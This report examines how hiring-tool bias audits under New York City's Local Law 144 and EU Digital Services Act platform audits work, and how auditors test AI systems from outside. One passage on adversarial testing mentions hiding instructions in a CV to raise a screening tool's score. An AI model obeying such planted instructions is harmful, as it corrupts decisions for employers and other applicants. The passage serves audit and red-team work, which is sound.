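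Suppose 100 applicants are known to belong to a group and the tool selected 40 of them. The most selected group has a rate of 0.5, so the published ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Another 50 applicants did not state their group. In the worst case, all 50 belong to this group and the tool rejected them all. The group's selection rate is then 40 / 150 = 0.27, and its ratio is 0.53. In the best case, all 50 belong to it and the tool selected them all, so the rate is 90 / 150 = 0.6 and the ratio is 1.2. The published 0.8 is therefore compatible with anything from 0.53 to 1.2. (At the upper end, this group would itself have the highest rate, and the other groups' ratios would have to be recalculated against it.)

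Using these bounds, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, since the missing applicants are unlikely all to come from one group. They also tried a milder assumption, that applicants of unknown race or sex are divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants. In the example, if the group makes up a fifth of the known applicants, it would also make up 10 of the 50 unknown ones, and its ratio would be between 0.73 and 0.91. Under this milder assumption, 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8.

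Even the 28% is pessimistic, because its lower bounds are still calculated as if the tool rejected every missing member of the group. It also includes ratios that were already below 0.8. But people who decline to state their race may differ from those who state it, so the milder assumption may be wrong.

Auditors could narrow the range without asking applicants anything further, because they usually know whether the tool selected each applicant even when they do not know the applicant's race. Suppose it selected 20 of the 50 applicants of unknown race and rejected 30. In the worst case, the group gains only the 30 rejected applicants, so its selection rate is 40 / 130 and its ratio is 0.62. In the best case, it gains only the 20 selected applicants, so its rate is 60 / 120 and its ratio is 1.0. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require auditors to publish selection rates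 for applicants of unknown race or sex, which would let any reader do this calculation.

Some companies made sweeping claims despite this much uncertainty. One vendor announced that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including tools for which the vast majority of applicants' demographic data was missing. Gerchick and colleagues cite as examples audits by BABL AI, the firm with which Lam and colleagues are affiliated, and found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. That may be partly because a company whose tool failed would have little reason to publish the report.

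### Employers that published nothing

To see what a job applicant could find, Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and the notices that candidates are supposed to receive under the law. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

A missing report does not show whether an employer complied with the law. The employer might not use this kind of hiring software, or it might have decided that recruiters' judgement outweighs the software's score, which would put the tool outside the law. It might have posted the report somewhere the students didn't look, or it might be breaking the law. An outsider cannot tell which, because the employer decides whether the law covers its tool and does not have to disclose its decision. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

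Null compliance also limits what the published ratios can show about hiring tools in general. An employer that commissions an audit and dislikes the result has an incentive to reconsider whether the law covers its tool. If some employers decide it doesn't and withhold the audit, the tools with published audits will look better than the full set of tools in use. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat the 116 audits as a representative sample.

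Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the city before using a covered tool. This would help the city find late or missing renewals, but employers could still decide that the law doesn't cover them. To close that gap, employers would have to declare every hiring tool they use and give their reasons for any they consider exempt.

### The auditors' difficulties

Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that New York City's law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors described serious difficulty getting data, and worried that the law left so much room for interpretation that a company acting in bad faith could pick whatever made it look good. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, could identify only about 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit.

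When auditors do get data, it usually comes from the company they are auditing. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino report that the law does not specify the data's source or the period it should cover, and that the population figures in some published audits suggest the applicants were not from New York. They recommend that regulators examine a small random share of audited systems in depth, running each system with its developers to check that the submitted data match it. A company that supplied a flattering dataset would then risk being caught, and these checks would cost far less than re-examining every tool.

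### Enforcement

DCWP did little to detect violations in the first two years. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

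Companies might successfully contest some of the 17 potential violations, but the difference is too large to be explained by fine points of interpretation. Anyone who checked the audits against a list of requirements would have seen some of the faults. For example, the date of first use is compulsory, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find it in 86% of the audits they examined. DCWP did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office.

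DCWP otherwise relied on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Even a working hotline would probably have received few complaints, because rejected applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know was used. An employer that skips the audit may well also fail to notify applicants that it uses a tool.

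DCWP accepted most of the recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* tells employers to prepare for stronger enforcement, which would benefit DCI because it conducts bias audits. Cunningham and Witt (2026), two lawyers who advise employers, also treat the review as a sign of where regulation is heading.

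A November briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), gives better evidence of a change. It reports that DCWP has a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. These changes make penalties under Local Law 144 more likely than they were in 2025, when Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action. However, the agency also polices prices, subscriptions and chatbots, so hiring tools will get only part of its attention.

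### The value of a public metric

Much of this criticism was possible only because the law required auditors to calculate the same statistic and employers to publish it. Before the law took effect, a vendor could claim that its tool was fair and keep the figures private. Gerchick and colleagues used the published figures to detect duplicated results, impossible ratios and random data. They have released their dataset and code, so others can check the findings or add later audits. Critics of Schellman's or Grant Thornton's confidence surveys have no comparable data.

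The lack of a pass mark may have made employers more willing to publish low ratios. More than half of the audits include at least one ratio below 0.8. If a low ratio had meant giving up the tool, some employers might have withheld those results or found a more lenient auditor. A future law with a threshold would need much stronger checks on the data and on who has to publish.

The city is still gathering evidence. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

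New York City's law draws on federal guidelines from 1978, which contain the four-fifths rule, and the EEOC plans to rescind its part of them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the agency expected to act in November, with effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the proposal to the White House for review. New York's auditors could still calculate impact ratios, because the city's law never depended on the rule's 0.8 threshold, but employers would find it easier to dismiss a low ratio.

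The city depends on the federal government for its list of groups. Its rules require ratios for each sex and racial category that employers must report to the EEOC. In December 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to end that reporting, according to *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026). The city may now have to write its own list.

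## What have the EU's compulsory audits of large platforms shown?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, requires yearly outside audits of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including YouTube, TikTok, Amazon and Google Search. Auditors must conclude whether each one complied with dozens of duties, and they mostly choose their own tests. New York City, by contrast, told auditors what to calculate but did not ask them for a conclusion.

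Many of these services run on recommender systems, which choose and order the posts, videos or products each user sees. These systems learn from what users do, so they behave differently for each user and change often. The law still requires accounting and consulting firms to give reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels, that the services comply. It also gives these auditors much more access than the imaginary employer's auditor could get from a vendor. Their reports therefore show how much auditors establish when they have good access but vague criteria.

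### Article 37 and its rules on evidence

Article 37 of the DSA requires each platform to commission and pay for its own audit. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) explains how the article works with the delegated regulation, the European Commission's more detailed rules for these audits. The platform must give auditors its data and documents and let them visit its premises, question its staff and use its computer systems, including testing environments. Auditors need expertise in risk management and the relevant technology. They must not have sold the platform other services in the previous year, and they cannot audit it for more than ten consecutive years or accept a fee that depends on the result.

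For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". "Positive with comments" means that the platform complied, but the auditor has remarks about its benchmarks or recommends minor improvements. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Auditors who can't reach a conclusion must explain why. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to respond to the recommendations. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and proposes another way to comply.

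The regulation requires evidence to be relevant, sufficient to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion, and reliable in the auditor's professional judgement. Samples must be representative, and the platform may not interfere with how the auditor selects them. But the regulation sets no sample sizes or acceptable error rates. If a platform has to handle complaints in a "timely" manner, one auditor could read 25 complaints and accept replies within 72 hours, while another could analyse 25,000 and require them within 24 hours, and both could say they had followed the rules.

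According to Zornetta, the large auditing firms warned the Commission during its consultation that leaving auditors to define the criteria would make platforms harder to compare and might undermine auditors' independence.

### Two rounds of results

Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports that 18 of the 19 platforms in the first round, published in late 2024, received negative reports with qualified or adverse opinions. KPMG's Dutch firm has compared the reports from both rounds in more detail. KPMG sells these audits and audited Amazon, AliExpress and TikTok in the first round, so it was partly describing its own work and clients. But the audit reports are public, so anyone can check its counts.

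| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall negative | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Overall positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall positive | 0 | 1 |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

These figures come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), although the first round's overall counts are calculated from its percentages. They suggest that Compact's 18 consists of 16 negative opinions and two reports with no overall opinion. KPMG's earlier *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) mentions two overall disclaimers in one place, but elsewhere names three platforms, AliExpress, Facebook and Instagram, whose auditors disclaimed an overall opinion or gave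 none. The main reason in each case was an open Commission investigation. At least two of the 18 platforms therefore did not fail in the ordinary sense, because their auditors had not reached an overall view.

The overall opinions are a poor measure of how well a platform complies, since one failure is enough for a negative opinion. X's auditor counted 75 duties in 2025, and a platform with that many would receive four or five negative conclusions at the second round's average rate of 6%. Some failures are also much less serious than others. The duty that platforms failed most often in 2025, with 43% negative conclusions, was to tell people promptly what had happened to their report of illegal content and how to contest the decision.

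Some of the fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% is probably progress, but the second round included four platforms that had never been audited, so the two groups differ. KPMG's percentages for individual duties also exclude those on which auditors reached no conclusion. If an auditor finds a breach one year and reaches no conclusion the next, the average improves even though the platform may have changed nothing.

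Wikipedia's results show another problem with these averages. The site was the only platform with no negative conclusions in the first round, but it had the highest share of them in the second. Its auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that conclusion to every duty in the article. A failure on one part of an article could therefore count as several negative conclusions.

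Negative conclusions about recommender systems fell to zero in 2025, from between 13% and 25% depending on the duty. KPMG still found that many platforms explained too little about how their systems weigh different factors. No platform's controls over its recommender systems were good enough for auditors to rely on without also checking individual cases or results. KPMG's two comparisons cover 2024 and 2025, and the third round of reports was due in late November 2026.

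### One duty, several tests

In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined how auditors had tested the same duties on different platforms. They read the first-round audit reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, all by EY, and on TikTok, by KPMG. They chose duties that an auditor can hardly check from documents alone. Articles 27(3) and 38 give users control over recommendations, including an option that does not rely on profiling (automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests). Article 28(2) bans advertising based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor, and Article 26(3) bans it when the profiling uses sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions.

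| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | EY compared recommendations before and after changing the options | EY checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | KPMG could not get enough evidence about all the changes to the systems during the period |
| No profiling-based ads for minors | EY stated that YouTube's sorting of minors and adults was reasonably accurate, but gave no figures | EY accepted the age that users give | KPMG gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, which the Commission was investigating |
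| No ads based on sensitive data | EY checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | EY pointed to advertisers' contractual responsibility for their data | KPMG tested whether the system blocked ads containing forbidden keywords |

None of the three advertising tests would reveal whether the platform's own algorithm had learned to use sensitive information indirectly. Suppose an advertiser sells glucose monitors and selects no health category. If people who watch videos about insulin tend to click on the ad, the algorithm might learn to show it mainly to them. The advertiser would have kept to the allowed categories, its contract and the keyword list, but the ad would still have reached people because of a probable illness.

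EY came closest to testing an algorithm when it changed YouTube's options and looked at the results. But Solarova and colleagues found no measure of how large the effect was. An option that replaced 2 of 50 recommended videos would influence the recommendations, but most users would not notice. Checking that Facebook had a working menu shows even less, because a menu can work even if its settings have almost no effect.

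KPMG was more open about the limits of its audit, writing that it could not determine whether TikTok's options had worked properly throughout the period because it lacked evidence about all the changes to the systems. Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while platforms that were about as hard to test received positive ones. A reader comparing the platforms' results could therefore rank TikTok below YouTube because KPMG had been more cautious than EY.

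The study by Solarova and colleagues covers only the public versions of four reports, so the auditors may have done more than they published. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* lists eight major social media platforms, including X, whose auditor was unusually critical, so Solarova and colleagues are wrong to describe the four as all the first-round reports on such platforms. Their study is good evidence that EY and KPMG tested the same duties differently, but it does not show how every auditor worked. They recommend adding tests with simulated users and keeping conventional audits for duties such as governance and security.

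### Benchmarks that platforms set for themselves

Holznagel read most of the first-round reports and argues that auditors avoided deciding what the law means. In its audit of Facebook, EY usually copied the text of a legal duty as its audit criterion and added Meta's own definition of any vague term, if there was one. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and in its report EY left Meta to define ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

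Those definitions affect what an audit checks. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook set its own threshold, which starts at seven infringements in a year and results in a 24-hour block. An auditor could verify that Facebook always applied this rule correctly and never ask whether three infringements should already count as frequent.

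More seriously, campaign groups had reported that profiling-based recommendations on Facebook and Instagram did not stay off after users switched them off. EY did not mention this. Holznagel attributes the omission to EY's failure to work out what the duty requires, since an auditor who had decided that users need an effective choice would probably have tested whether the choice lasted.

The published definitions are still useful. Outsiders learned from the audits that Facebook treated 72 hours as a "timely" response to a complaint, and a regulator or a campaign group can now argue that this is too slow.

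Holznagel also found little practical testing. EY said it checked that Facebook confirms receipt of reports about illegal content by inspecting "a submission" and the confirmation that followed. Under an earlier German law on social media, testers instead sent in a substantial number of reports and recorded how platforms handled them. That method could reveal whether a platform answers more slowly in some languages or for some kinds of content.

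The auditors' treatment of algorithms is hard to reconcile with reasonable assurance. In its YouTube report, EY stated that it gave no assurance of any kind about how the platform's algorithmic systems were designed, run or monitored. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. EY did inspect documentation and code to check that the main factors in YouTube's recommendations matched its public description. This is evidence that the description is accurate, but it does not show what the system recommends to particular users, such as a depressed 15-year-old.

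The delegated regulation makes tests of algorithms compulsory only where the auditor has "reasonable doubts" about compliance. Holznagel argues that research, press investigations and whistleblowers' accounts should have raised such doubts, and that auditors could have tested the systems even without them. EY had a legal right to the access it needed, so lack of access does not explain why it tested so little.

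Auditors were just as cautious about systemic risks, such as harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights, which platforms must assess and reduce under Articles 34 and 35. Albert reviewed all nineteen first-round reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, written for the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory. He found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process. For example, a platform must assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on systemic risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but did not say whether any particular feature should have been assessed.

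### The auditors' defence

The firms can reasonably reply that lawmakers gave them an almost impossible task. Compact points out that platforms can define terms such as "easy to access" and "user friendly" for themselves. Zornetta adds that there are few precedents for giving reasonable assurance on such systems, and that doing so is practically impossible without shared benchmarks. Accounting firms also don't have a court's authority to settle what the law means. If each firm decided what "frequently" means, a platform's duties would depend on which firm it hired.

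This explains why EY used Meta's definitions, but not why it did not comment on them. The regulation lets auditors comment on the platform's benchmark even when their conclusion is positive. EY could have reported that Facebook applied its limit of seven infringements correctly and added that the limit seemed lenient.

The first year was also difficult for practical reasons. The Commission finished the delegated regulation after the first audit period had begun, and many platforms had little experience with the controls that auditors expected to find. KPMG reports that auditors relied at least partly on direct checks of cases and results for 79.5% of their work, since they often could not depend on the platforms' controls. These difficulties are a weaker excuse for the second round, because the auditors by then had a year's experience. KPMG found that they still described their testing methods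 inconsistently.

The most contentious part of the defence concerns open investigations. The European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong, advised auditors that they should often decline to conclude on a duty the Commission was already investigating, saying that the Commission might hold important evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Because of these investigations, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's.

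Holznagel considers these gaps illegitimate. Article 37 contains no exemption for duties under investigation, and EY itself wrote that Meta had cooperated fully. The auditors' argument gives some reason to withhold a positive conclusion, because an auditor would be rash to declare that a platform complies when a regulator may have proof that it doesn't, but much less reason to withhold a negative one. If a platform can't produce a risk assessment that the law requires, the auditor has found a breach whatever else the Commission knows.

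When auditors decline to reach a conclusion, the question can also stay open for a long time. KPMG counted 15 investigations under the DSA by January 2026, three of which the Commission had concluded.

### X and its two auditors

X, formerly Twitter, is a rare case in which two auditors of the same company can be compared. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over systemic risks. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, went against the industry's advice and examined the duties under investigation, stating that its findings did not prejudge any official proceedings. According to Albert, FTI was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on Articles 34 and 35.

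X published FTI's report as *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024). FTI found that X had not properly assessed the risks of each of its recommender systems. It also criticised X for counting its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a safeguard. Under that policy, X leaves some borderline posts up but limits their spread, and leaving them up could also create risks.

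X had to respond in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). Albert reports that the company refused to carry out the recommendations on systemic risks. X cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. The next year X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group.

| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
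|---|---|---|
| Publish full reports on content moderation (15.1) | Negative | Positive |
| Explain what matters most in recommendations (27.2) | Negative | Positive |
| Protect minors (28.1) | Negative | Positive |
| Give priority to trusted flaggers (22.1) | Positive with comments | Positive |
| Avoid deceptive design (25.1) | Negative | No conclusion |
| Consider what influences systemic risks (34.2) | Negative | No conclusion |
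| Reduce systemic risks (35.1) | Negative | No conclusion |
| Keep a public archive of ads (39.1) | Positive with comments | No conclusion |
| Give researchers access to public data (40.12) | Positive | No conclusion |

BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* gives no conclusion on ten duties, all under investigation, and no negative conclusion on any other. Some of BDO's results in the table are inferred from X (2025), the company's response to the audit, which lists the 14 duties that received comments. Each concerned a situation that had not arisen during the audit period, such as an official crisis, and BDO recommended no improvements on any of them. FTI had recommended changes to X's age checks, complaint handling, advertising information and much else.

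BDO nevertheless called its overall opinion "negative" because of the ten duties it had not tested, and said the opinion would otherwise have been positive with comments. Auditors more usually issue a disclaimer in such cases. EY was in a similar position with Facebook and Instagram in 2025 and gave no overall opinion.

The period covered by FTI's audit ended in August 2024 and BDO's ran from then until June 2025, so X may have fixed some of the problems, but BDO's account of its work leaves it unclear whether X did. FTI had failed X's moderation reports partly because they gave too little information about the accuracy of automated tools, which the law requires platforms to disclose. BDO listed eleven steps for checking the same duty, and none mentions accuracy or error rates.

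Another duty requires platforms to enforce their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". FTI passed X on this with comments, after finding that accounts with many followers or verified status seemed to get different treatment. BDO defined the phrase as "performed in accordance with X's policies". It then questioned staff, read the policies, found suitable language in them and gave a positive conclusion. It did not describe checking any enforcement decisions. BDO also gave a "positive" conclusion on the duty to explain content rules clearly, even though it wrote in the next sentence that X "partially complied".

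An outside complaint also casts doubt on one of BDO's results. Trusted flaggers are organisations that national authorities have approved to report illegal content, and platforms must handle their reports first. In March 2025, within BDO's audit period, the digital rights network EDRi (2025) complained that X was sending trusted flaggers to an online form that worked in only one EU language, English. FTI had already warned that X's help pages directed them to the wrong site. If EDRi was right, an auditor could have found the fault by trying the form in French.

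The table of conclusions in FTI's audit report lists the duty to confirm receipt of a report twice, once as negative and once as positive, probably because of a copying error. FTI also noted that it could collect less evidence in some areas because of X's concerns about commercially or legally privileged information.

FTI missed some important problems too. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million after investigating its blue checkmark, its archive of ads and researchers' access to data, according to Irish Examiner's *Irish arm of Elon Musk's X records loss of €240.5m*. FTI had passed X on the archive, with comments, and on researchers' access, without comments. Zornetta notes that FTI relied on X's internal processes to judge access, and that the Commission had already reached the opposite preliminary view. X intends to challenge the fine in court. A harsher auditor is evidently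 not always more accurate, but FTI at least gave conclusions that could be proved wrong, while BDO gave none on these subjects.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

X gave no reason for changing auditors in its response to BDO's audit, and nobody has shown that it was looking for a more lenient report. Companies change auditors for ordinary reasons such as price, and some EU rules on other audits require them to do so periodically because long relationships can weaken an auditor's independence. AliExpress also changed auditors between the two rounds.

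X did not need to pressure BDO, however, because the European Contact Group had published its advice and X could expect a member firm to give no conclusion on the duties under investigation. BDO could comply with every independence rule in Article 37 and still be a convenient choice for X. The rules forbid a fee that depends on the audit's result, but an auditor can still worry about being hired again the following year.

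The small number of suitable firms makes this worse. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert, and Zornetta notes that many of the accounting firms already did business with the platforms they examined. A firm that becomes known for harsh reports could lose several large clients. A platform that wants a new auditor has few to choose from, and they may all follow the same guidance.

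Solarova and colleagues mention compulsory rotation and publicly funded auditors as alternatives. Rotation would limit how close auditors get to the platforms they audit, but it would also give a platform an excuse to drop a critical auditor. Platforms would lose the power to do this if the Commission appointed the auditors and charged platforms for the work, but the Commission would need enough expertise to choose well.

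An easier reform would be to require platforms to publish their reasons for changing auditors, and new auditors to explain each conclusion that differs from their predecessor's. BDO would then have had to say whether X had added the missing accuracy figures to its moderation reports or whether BDO thought the law did not require them.

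## What can an auditor learn by testing a system from outside?

EY and KPMG had a legal right to look inside the platforms they audited, yet they did little testing of how the algorithms behaved. Such tests need only black-box access, which researchers have used to experiment on hiring models, a health chatbot and TikTok.

### Matched pairs

An impact ratio below 0.8 could mean that a tool is biased or that the groups' qualifications differ. An auditor can distinguish between these explanations with a matched-pair test, which involves submitting two applications that are identical except for an attribute such as the applicant's apparent race. If the results differ consistently, the attribute must be the cause. Social scientists have tested human employers this way for decades.

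Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, applied the method to 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. They made eight versions of each, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, by replacing names, pronouns and other clues. To check that the clues worked, they had language models identify the intended race and sex in each version, and accuracy was mostly above 90%. They then asked eight models to rate every version from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones.

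Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a larger test on fourteen models. They took 6,006 real US job postings and invented four pairs of candidates for each, giving 24,024 pairs per model. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

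Only the pairs in which the two candidates received different answers reveal anything about a gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, produced 1,396 such pairs. It preferred the White candidate in 953 and the Black candidate in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12% of the total. If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs should split about evenly. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, measures how far they depart from that:

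(|953 − 443| − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured White candidates. Nine favoured Black candidates by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, although two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models. But their study included only one older model, and Gaebler and colleagues had found that a version of GPT-3.5 rated women and minorities higher. The two teams used different applications and instructions, and perhaps different versions of the model, so even the direction of a bias can evidently depend on the test.

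What an auditor finds can also depend on which output they examine. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of 2,484 CVs and had five models estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a short recommendation for each. The average salary estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men, depending on the model and the role it played. The suggested jobs differed only slightly by sex, with somewhat more management roles for men, so an auditor who examined only the job suggestions might have found little to report.

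Besides changing names, titles and pronouns between versions, the researchers in that study described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic", as real CVs and references often do. Where they could detect a separate effect of the name, title and pronouns, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the salary gap. An auditor has to decide whether the descriptive words are part of the attribute under test, because the size of the gap depends on whether they are included.

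An audit's result can also depend on the format of the question. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five current models, which rated, approved or ranked applicants for jobs, loans and medical care. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction. When the models ranked four candidates, the one listed first in the request gained about a tenth of a place, an effect at least as large as the estimate for any demographic group. Vohra and Ravikiran argue that a result applies only to the format and wording the auditor used.

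A matched-pair test that varies only names also can't detect bias that depends on something else, such as the penalty for career breaks in the imaginary employer's instructions.

### Test sets with known answers

Two matched applicants can receive the same wrong answer, so comparing their results doesn't measure accuracy. To measure it, the auditor needs cases for which experts have already settled the right answer.

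In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a service that OpenAI launched in January 2026 to advise people how urgently they need a doctor. Clinicians wrote 60 short cases, and three physicians independently decided how urgent each was. The researchers submitted every case in 16 variations, changing details such as the patient's race or a relative's reassuring remark, and collected 960 responses. In 33 of the 64 responses to clear emergencies, or 52%, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department.

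Those 64 responses came from four cases, which described two conditions, each with and without test results. One of the conditions, an asthma attack, accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When the researchers added four textbook emergencies, such as a stroke, the service made no such errors in 128 responses. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT Health mishandled this asthma attack, but the 52% is a poor estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general. A better estimate would require more cases, because the 16 variations of each case measure how consistently the service handles that case.

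The researchers also made the service choose one of four letters and told it not to ask clarifying questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that language models behave differently in this format than when they answer freely. Other tests have produced lower error rates. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. In high-risk cases the rates were between 8% and 22%. Both the products and the cases differ from those in the first study, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference, if any, is due to better models.

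### Searching for failures

In adversarial testing, the auditor tries to make the system fail. With the screening tool, that could mean hiding instructions in a CV, trying many phrasings and refining those that raise the score. An auditor can find faults this way that would appear only once in many thousands of ordinary applications.

The success rate of such a search doesn't show how often the system fails in ordinary use. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, looked for everyday decisions in which AI agents chose differently when assigned different demographic identities. They tried 804 combinations of an activity and a demographic trait, dropped scenarios that produced little difference, and let a model try again up to three times. They found 506 cases, which is 63% of 804, but that figure partly depends on how persistently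 they searched, and they warn that their collection doesn't estimate how often such cases occur.

An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that its value depends on how well the method distinguishes unsafe systems from safe ones. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, its failure divides the odds that a system is unsafe by nine, because 10% of unsafe systems resist the attack and 90% of safe ones do. If the attack instead succeeds against 85% of safe systems and still succeeds against 90% of unsafe ones, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. Most auditors don't know these rates, but they can test a method on a system with a planted fault before relying on it. Vohra and Ravikiran tested their statistics this way. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but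 could not reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less.

### Simulated users on a live service

Recommender systems adapt to each user, so an auditor can learn little from a single request. The auditor can instead create accounts that behave like users and record what the service shows each account.

Solarova and colleagues, who criticised the first platform audits, propose such a test for the EU's ban on profiling-based advertising to minors. The auditor creates two sets of accounts that differ only in age, one for users aged 14 to 17 and the other for users aged 18 to 25. Software gives each account an interest, such as gaming or beauty, and spreads interests, sexes and locations evenly across both sets. Each account searches for and watches videos on its topic to build up a history, and then uses the platform for up to an hour a day for perhaps 20 days. The auditor then counts the ads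 that match each account's interest. If minors do not see significantly fewer matching ads than adults, Solarova and colleagues would treat this as proof that the platform profiles minors.

The rule that a platform fails if the test finds no significant difference between minors and adults needs changing. A small test rarely finds a significant difference, so a platform could fail just because the auditor used too few accounts. A platform that profiled nobody would also fail, since minors and adults would see equally few ads matching their interests.

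The same group used a better measure when it ran a version of the test on TikTok in December 2025. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) compared three pairs of accounts. The accounts in each pair had the same sex and interest, but one was aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. After a day of building a history, each account used TikTok for an hour a day for ten days. The researchers collected 7,095 videos, and a model classified 1,346 of them as advertising. For each account, they calculated the share of ads that matched its interest and subtracted a baseline, the share of ads on that topic shown to accounts of the same age with other interests.

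| Type of advertising | Minors' accounts | Adults' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ads that TikTok is paid to show | 28 ads, no consistent pattern | 515 ads, 10 to 16 points above the baseline |
| Other commercial posts, such as influencers' promotions | 237 posts, 84 to 93 points above the baseline | 566 posts, 60 to 87 points above the baseline |

The legal ban covers only ads that the platform is paid to show. Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok formally complies, but that minors still receive commercial posts closely matched to their interests. The second finding is well supported. However, the study's accounts had liked and saved videos on their topic, so the system would probably have sent them more posts on it, commercial or not.

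The evidence of compliance is weaker. The minors' accounts received only 28 paid ads, and one account received none. Of the gaming account's 7 paid ads, 3 were about gaming, compared with 2 of the 21 shown to the other minors' accounts. The difference was statistically significant in the researchers' own test, but the samples are too small to establish whether TikTok profiles minors.

### What a clean result allows

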